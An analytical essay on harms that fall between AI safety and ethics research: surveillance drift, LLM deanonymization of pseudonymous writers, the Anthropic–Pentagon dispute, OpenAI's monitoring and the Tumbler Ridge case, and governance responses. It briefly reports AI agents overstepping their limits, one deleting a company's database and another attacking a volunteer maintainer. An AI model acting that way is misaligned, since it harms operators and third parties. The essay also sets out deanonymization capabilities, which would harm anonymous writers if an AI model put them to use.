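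The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In comments reported by LatestLY, Birhane rejected the idea that only a small part of the field is harmful and called surveillance "pervasive and normalised". Kalluri (2023), an earlier version of the study with a smaller dataset, supports this by showing that the work was not confined to a few specialised laboratories. At 74% of the institutions whose papers had led to patents, most of those papers had led to surveillance patents.

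The figures show how usable the research is for surveillance, not how much surveillance it has caused. A patent proves that someone thought of an application, which may never have become a product. "Data about people" also covers a driverless car's detection of pedestrians, which few people would want to stop. And the field grew enormously between the 1990s and the 2010s, so the fivefold rise doesn't mean that surveillance's share of the field rose fivefold.

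The study's observations about language may be more useful for understanding how surveillance widens without a decision. It found that papers often referred to people as "objects". A researcher who improves object detection doesn't seem to be making a choice about surveillance, and a reviewer who reads the paper has no obvious reason to raise the issue.

### Old writing becomes identifiable

People who write under a pseudonym have also relied on the high cost of identifying them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, then tested whether AI agents could identify them. The agents correctly identified 226 (67%), at a cost of $1–4 each. They named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to answer in the rest.

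Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the main change is the price. They also warn that their test was easier than real cases because the users in it had never tried to hide. One identification in ten was wrong, and an employer or a police force might still act on a wrong one.

By December 2026, a model could sometimes identify an anonymous writer from a single text without searching the web. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, but the model named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

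Most people are still much safer than these figures suggest. A related model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it said it didn't know. The people at risk are those who have published a lot under a name the model has learned, including many academics, journalists and activists. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models already trained on them.

Anonymous research papers can also reveal who wrote them. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports that a model given only a paper's title and abstract picked its author from five candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 human researchers. Random guessing would give 20%, so the human result looks unusually poor, perhaps because it rests on only about 100 judgements. The model's score is about twice chance, which is worrying for peer review but far from certain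 identification.

In these cases, surveillance can widen without a new camera or database. People who reviewed for the conference in 2020 could reasonably expect to stay anonymous, and the rules haven't changed since, but their reviews now reveal more than they did when they were written.

### Why neither community measures drift

AI ethics researchers have mostly approached surveillance through bias and consent, with face recognition as the main example. An audit like *Gender Shades* tests whether a product works equally well for everyone. A company can pass by making its product more accurate for darker-skinned women, and the police may then have fewer reservations about using it everywhere. Research on consent usually concerns the moment when an organisation collects data. Surveillance spreads to new uses after that, and the people affected may have willingly agreed to the first use.

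Safety researchers have concentrated on states that misuse AI and on small groups that use it to take power. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Such scenarios usually involve somebody who wants control and a point at which they get it. Flock's network grew without either, though it would be very useful to a government that wanted control.

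Reviewing each step separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a review board approves any change that increases the number of people under surveillance by no more than 10%. After 25 increases of 10%, the system covers about 10.8 times as many people as at the start (1.1²⁵), with the board's approval each time. European data protection law is better because it includes a test of whether a new use is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. But that test, too, generally applies to one use at a time.

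A standard test would have to follow an organisation for years and record who it watches, what data it combines and what it does with the results. Neither a benchmark nor an audit of a finished product does that. This may help explain why Silva and Oduro counted only 27 papers on surveillance, even though scholars in law and sociology have written about function creep for decades.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

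In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over lawful surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that would permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

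The company's case on surveillance was about the accumulation of data. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for the whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

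Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, Newsday reported. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said the Pentagon had offered compromises. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," he told CBS News in *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception.

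A serious democratic argument supports the Pentagon's side. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither chose Anthropic to set limits on the state. A company can also change its terms whenever it likes.

The disagreement arose because Parnell was talking about surveillance that the law forbids, while Amodei was talking about surveillance that it allows. A contract for all lawful uses would exclude the first kind but permit the second, so it wouldn't stop surveillance from widening through lawful steps. Anthropic's restriction was also weak, because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Amodei also didn't specify in his statement how many people's records an agency could combine before the surveillance became "mass", which is especially hard to settle when the number rises gradually.

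On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The results conflict. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported Michael's response that the company was still a designated risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October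 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Both cases are about how the government treated a supplier, so neither will determine whether an agency may use AI to analyse the records it buys about Americans.

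### Watching users to keep them safe

AI companies also monitor their own users, and much of the pressure to do so comes from people trying to prevent harm. The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and California's law on companion chatbots both press companies to respond when a user is suicidal. To do that, a company needs software that checks every user's conversations for signs of suicide risk.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user planning to harm other people, they passed the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers could ban the account and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer it to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an exception for users under 18. If such a user was considering suicide,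 the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

There are good reasons for that exception, but it required OpenAI to know which users were under 18. In January 2026 the company began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account had existed and what time of day it was used. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. A rule meant to protect children has thus given OpenAI a reason to analyse adults' habits and sometimes to ask for their photos.

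Such records can also cause harm. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had handled for appeals about age. Yet a company that refuses to estimate ages must either treat every adult like a child or leave children with the version for adults.

People who typed their worries into ChatGPT in 2023 wanted an answer. Software has since begun scanning such messages for signs of violence or suicide and for clues to the user's age, and strangers sometimes read them too. Each addition is hard to oppose because its purpose is sympathetic, which also distinguishes this gradual expansion from the example of the employer with the loyalty reports.

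### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They had found signs of what the company calls the "furtherance of violent activities", according to CJDC TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities (Fortune, 2026). The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

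On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people at a home and a school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and gave them information about her use of ChatGPT. The company did not learn that she had opened a second account after the ban until the police announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

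OpenAI said the first account had not met its threshold for a referral, but published versions of the threshold differ. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, quotes the company as requiring a risk that is "imminent and credible". A credible plan with no date would meet the first version but not the second, under which an attack more than seven months away could hardly count as imminent.

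OpenAI lowered the threshold within weeks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would have alerted the police. In April Altman apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

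Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved anyone, since that depends on what the messages said and what the police would have done about them. The ban clearly didn't help. The user lost one account, and no one outside the company learned that its staff had been worried.

### Finding a rare danger among millions

Warning signs look obvious after an attack, but the company has to pick them out beforehand from the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, including novelists, teenagers showing off, and angry people who will never hurt anyone.

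Suppose 80 of 800 million users are planning to kill someone. Software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They refer 90% of the real attackers to the police, and wrongly refer 1% of the others:

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Chance that a person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80 | About 800 million | 1 in 10 million |
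| After the software | 72 | 80,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| After the reviewers | 65 | 800 | 1 in 13 |

Even with these invented error rates, which favor the company, the police would visit 12 harmless people for every dangerous one. Strangers would also have read the private conversations of 80,000 people who had no plan to attack anyone, and the screening would miss 15 of the 80 attackers.

The reviewers can change the outcome by changing their threshold. Suppose strict reviewers refer half of the attackers who reach them and 0.1% of the others, while lenient reviewers refer 99% and 10%:

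| Threshold | Attackers referred | Others referred | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 80 | 44 |
| Middle | 65 | 800 | 15 |
| Lenient | 71 | 8,000 | 9 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one brings in 29 more attackers and adds about 25 visits to harmless people for each of them. Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one brings in only six more attackers and adds 1,200 such visits for each. So someone can consistently support a lower threshold after Tumbler Ridge and oppose the next reduction.

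The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending the software's alerts straight to the police. It applies less to Van Rootselaar's account, which had already gone through the software and a human investigation, and had worried some of the people who read it. By then the chance of real danger was far higher than 1 in 10 million, though nobody has published enough to say how high.

### Whether companies should report more

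The argument for reporting is that if a company's employees believe a user may kill someone, they may be the only people able to warn anyone. The police may also have information the company lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address, that could make a vague worry clearer. Therapists in many places already accept a similar duty. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist who believes a patient will seriously harm someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

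But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger, among tens of thousands of other cases. According to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*, the company says that it tries to balance privacy against public safety and that overly broad referrals could cause distress, for example when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. Someone in a mental health crisis can also be injured in such a visit if the officers are armed.

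Reporting could also drive away the people it is meant to help. Some users say a chatbot stopped them from thinking about suicide, and they might not have confided in it if they had expected a report. Others would move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. A company with users worldwide also has to decide which police forces to trust, since criticising the government is a crime in some countries.

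A legal duty to report would need careful wording, because companies would have more to fear from missing an attack than from making many pointless referrals. American banks and other financial firms, for example, must report suspicious transactions or face penalties, so they err on the side of reporting. They filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must tell the police about a user. Legislators would have to debate and defend this rule, which would replace the companies' private judgement. OpenAI has already changed its own threshold once under pressure. To set a sensible threshold, legislators would need to know how many accounts companies flag, how many they refer, and how often the police find a real danger. They would also have to say whether the police may keep conversations from people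 who turn out to be harmless, and what else the police may use those conversations for.

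## Attempts to give these problems an owner

A law on when AI companies must alert the police would make legislators responsible for one narrow question about monitoring users. For the wider problems, people have tried a joint conference, shared research agendas, broader safety tests and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. Vulnerable users have gained the most from these attempts. Work on harm to third parties has mainly been about how to trace AI agents. Surveillance drift has had little attention, and some of the proposals would make it worse.

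### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is named for both communities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired the committee that started it in 2024, after momentum towards international cooperation on AI had stalled, according to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation. IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members. One of its committees includes Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller) cites a TED talk by Luccioni as a sign of how open the divide between the communities had become.

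Some of IASEAI's money comes from the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, records a grant to IASEAI of $1.85 million in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and another of $1.95 million on its 2026 page of the same title.

The association's first conference, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action, as the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) describes. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference a year later, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

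The second IASEAI conference included work on vulnerable users. Its proceedings, published in July 2026, contain a paper by Reese and colleagues on using language models to judge chatbots' replies to people with signs of psychosis, with clinical validation of the judgements. Such work could lead to the standard test that the field lacks, although this method judges only the replies. AIMII, a workshop at the conference, dealt with manipulation.

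DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes GRACE, a design for AI agents that is relevant to third parties. One component holds rules about which actions are permitted, which it learns from a human instructor's feedback. A second chooses the most effective action within those rules, and a third checks that the agent complies. Unlike the impact measures of the 2010s, such a system could be taught to treat an heirloom differently from rubbish. However, it protects third parties only if the instructor thinks to consider them.

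Another paper in the proceedings, by Li and colleagues, uses several cooperating AI agents to stop a model from sharing private information in the wrong context. This could protect a stranger named in a user's email, but it doesn't limit what the organisation running the model does with the email afterwards. Surveillance usually widens through that kind of later use.

### Whether the conferences still separate the topics

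Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI but complain that calls for papers, including its own, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They don't quote a call to support this. The proceedings aren't divided this way. They list papers alphabetically by first author, so a paper on fairness in recommendation systems comes shortly before a proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. But this order doesn't show how the organisers sorted submissions or chose reviewers, which matters more to someone whose paper needs both kinds of expertise.

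The complaint doesn't apply to the 2026 call for papers from the ethics conference AIES, which lists fairness, the control of AI systems and the safety of agents under one heading (AIES, 2026). Surveillance and wellbeing come under another, about AI in social institutions. The call therefore separates the design of systems from the places where people use them, so a paper on how a model's training affects psychiatric patients would belong under both.

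Roytburg and Miller propose joint tracks and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the results. They also suggest using safety researchers' interpretability tools in ethics audits, and having people affected by a system help define the values that its overseers enforce. Involving affected people would be useful for agents that meet strangers, since somebody has to find out what those strangers want.

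The proposed shared benchmark is less promising. It would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time, but jailbreaks and fairness have each been the subject of hundreds of papers. Third parties would benefit more from a benchmark that reported harm to them separately. Compulsory co-authorship could also produce co-authors in name only, though a mixed panel might notice.

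### Shared research agendas

A research agenda is meant to influence what people work on, before they have anything to submit to a conference. In May 2026, more than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for technical safety research. Bengio and colleagues had published the second *International AI Safety Report* that February, and the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that November.

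| Document | Third parties | Vulnerable users | Surveillance drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore priorities | Ways to identify agents and trace their actions | One of seven policy areas | Not one of the seven areas |
| Bengio and colleagues | About 5 pages on unreliable systems | About 7 pages on manipulation and 7 on human autonomy | No section of its own |
| World Internet Conference | Traceable responsibility for agents | Not one of the five risk areas | Not one of the five risk areas |

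The page counts are generous, because those sections cover many other subjects too.

The participants in Singapore went furthest on vulnerable users. They asked for better ways to measure sycophancy and for trials of chatbots' effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. This would give researchers a reason to run the kind of psychosis trial that both safety and ethics funders could reasonably decline to fund. The participants also pointed to a study by Dai and colleagues of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. The posts were public, so a company that looked beyond its own tests could have had an early warning.

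The Singapore participants set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which might have stopped an agent from deleting PocketOS's database. "Traceable identity" would have helped Scott Shambaugh find the operator of the agent that attacked him. But the participants present unsafe agents largely as an obstacle to businesses adopting them, and a business has more reason to worry about an agent that destroys its own data than about one that wastes a volunteer's time.

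The Singapore priorities also include monitoring people's use of chatbots to identify those who may be vulnerable. None of the seven areas covers surveillance, so no part of the agenda deals with what else companies might do with the results.

### Assessments that leave the rest to others

Roytburg and Miller accuse the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, of largely neglecting bias. That is too harsh, since the report covered bias until Bengio and colleagues dropped the topic from the 2026 edition.

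The report was narrowed even though some of the people involved had argued for broader views. One of the two lead writers was Carina Prunkl, who had drawn attention with Jess Whittlestone to the long-term effects of systems already in use. One of the informal reviewers was Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the report for treating safety too technically. Including people from both communities in a project doesn't guarantee a section on the problems that fall between them.

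In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the scientific panel that Bengio and colleagues want their report to complement. The panel is meant to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and it covers only non-military uses of AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would therefore probably fall outside its remit, although the dispute concerned the surveillance of civilians. The World Internet Conference also left out military uses.

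The World Internet Conference proposes that responsibility should reflect each party's actual control, information and ability to respond. In Shambaugh's case, the operator controlled the agent's permissions, several companies controlled the models, and GitHub controlled the site where the agent submitted its code. Under this principle each would have some responsibility, which is more useful than leaving the victim to find one culprit. But in an assessment of 24 countries, the conference found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so in most places someone like Shambaugh would have no obvious office to complain to.

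None of these documents obliges anyone to act. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the participants in Singapore acknowledged that better methods achieve little unless companies have stronger reasons to use them.

### Testing more than the model

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to test AI that could cover both halves of a divided problem. They called it sociotechnical safety evaluation, and it has three layers. Suppose an employer gives its staff a chatbot to help them cope with stress, and one employee comes to believe that his colleagues are plotting against him:

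| Layer | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model agree that there is a plot? | Score its replies to test messages |
| Human interaction | Do distressed employees believe the model and act on what it tells them? | Follow employees for several weeks |
| Systemic impact | After a year, what is the employer doing with the chats? | Study several companies through interviews and records |

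The chatbot could do well on the first layer and badly on the second. It might never agree that there is a plot, but ask so many sympathetic questions about it that the employee becomes more certain and confronts an innocent colleague. It could also do well on the first two layers and badly on the third, if managers begin using the chats to decide who can cope with a promotion. A test of the model alone would miss most of the harm to the vulnerable employee, the colleague and the staff whose chats are monitored.

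Weidinger and colleagues also suggested who should run the tests. Developers would be mainly responsible for testing the model, companies that build products with it for testing the interaction with users, and governments and other public bodies for testing the wider effects. The researchers reviewed existing tests and found that most covered only the model.

AI companies have since adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance score replies, so they belong to the first layer even though clinicians helped design them. Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations and OpenAI's four-week study with MIT belong to the second. Anthropic has also published research on AI's effects on jobs, a third-layer subject. But no company seems to make model releases depend on third-layer results, and nobody has applied the method to surveillance drift on a large scale.

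Companies can fairly object that a study of a model's wider effects may take years, and that they will have replaced the model by then. This objection is weaker for surveillance, because what researchers learn about how an employer monitors people would still be useful after the employer switches to a newer model.

### Assessors inside the companies

The second and third layers often require information that only companies have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently,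 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements give outsiders much better access than before. But all four organisations specialise in what models can do, how they behave or how they work internally, and none is a clinical, consumer or privacy organisation. They could investigate why a model flatters people, but they would need other experts to judge how the flattery affects someone with psychosis. Because OpenAI has to agree to the scope of each investigation, it has a say in whether anyone examines harm to users or strangers.

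Strauss and colleagues propose a different kind of access, in which outside researchers could study data from products in use. This suits slow harms better, because they appear in how people use a model after its release. Researchers would need extensive or carefully targeted access, because people in crisis are a tiny share of users.

Letting researchers read private conversations means using data that people gave for another purpose. The police, advertisers or a buyer in a bankruptcy could also want the same records. Researchers can reduce the risk by working from summaries of grouped conversations, as Anthropic's researchers did, or by sending their questions to a secure system that returns only totals. Both methods make it harder to check individual cases, which is acceptable for most questions but not for finding out why a particular person came to harm.

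Neither kind of access would be enough to assess surveillance drift. An AI company can see the instructions its customers send to a model, but usually not how an employer or a police force uses the answers. An assessor inside one company would likewise have seen only part of what MJ Rathbun did.

### Arguments for staying apart

Closer cooperation might weaken criticism. The organisers of a joint conference need both communities to keep coming, so they may avoid work that one of them finds insulting. Ethics researchers who think companies knowingly profit from harm could end up in discussions that treat every failure as an honest mistake. IASEAI's record so far is mildly reassuring. Its proceedings include "AI Greenwashing?", which compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. But Dobbe's experience suggests that a critic can take part in a project without changing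 what it covers.

Some disagreements also concern values, and more contact between the communities won't remove them. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints that keep the communities apart. Ethics researchers complain that work on extinction takes resources from people whom AI already harms. The complaint from an engineering perspective is that calls for justice can be too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller consider the two outlooks complementary and think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. This is plausible for the complaint about vagueness, which researchers could address by working together on a definition. It is less convincing for the complaint about resources, because the two sides would spend the same money differently even if they understood each other.

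People can work together without settling this disagreement. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears discrimination could both use a test of whether AI agents cheat strangers. One would treat the results as a warning about more capable systems, while the other would want to know who lost money. They could also share a study of flattery by AI systems. Surveillance is harder because they may disagree about what counts as harm. One could see software that reads every conversation to find dangerous users as a success, and the other could see it as a failure. Even then, they could agree to record who is being monitored and why, and argue about the results afterwards.

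Specialists from outside both communities may be better owners of these problems than either community. Clinicians already know how to run trials with people who might relapse. Security researchers are used to harm that spreads to strangers, since criminals often use one person's hacked computer to attack another's. AIES seems interested in learning from security researchers. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists a keynote by Tadayoshi Kohno on what AI ethics could learn from 25 years of computer security research.

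These specialists would still need safety researchers who can change how a model behaves and ethics researchers who can find out who is harmed. Clinicians can't retrain a chatbot, and security research usually assumes an attacker, but an agent can harm a stranger when nobody intended it to.

That suggests giving each problem a lead from the profession that knows the harm best, rather than merging the two communities. Clinicians could lead on vulnerable users if companies let them influence training as well as review finished models. Security researchers and the sites where agents operate could lead on third parties, beginning with identifiers for agents and a place to report damage. Surveillance drift already has a natural owner in countries with a data protection authority, which can order an organisation to open its records. But legislators would have to require these authorities to judge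 the combined effect of all uses of data, not only each new use.
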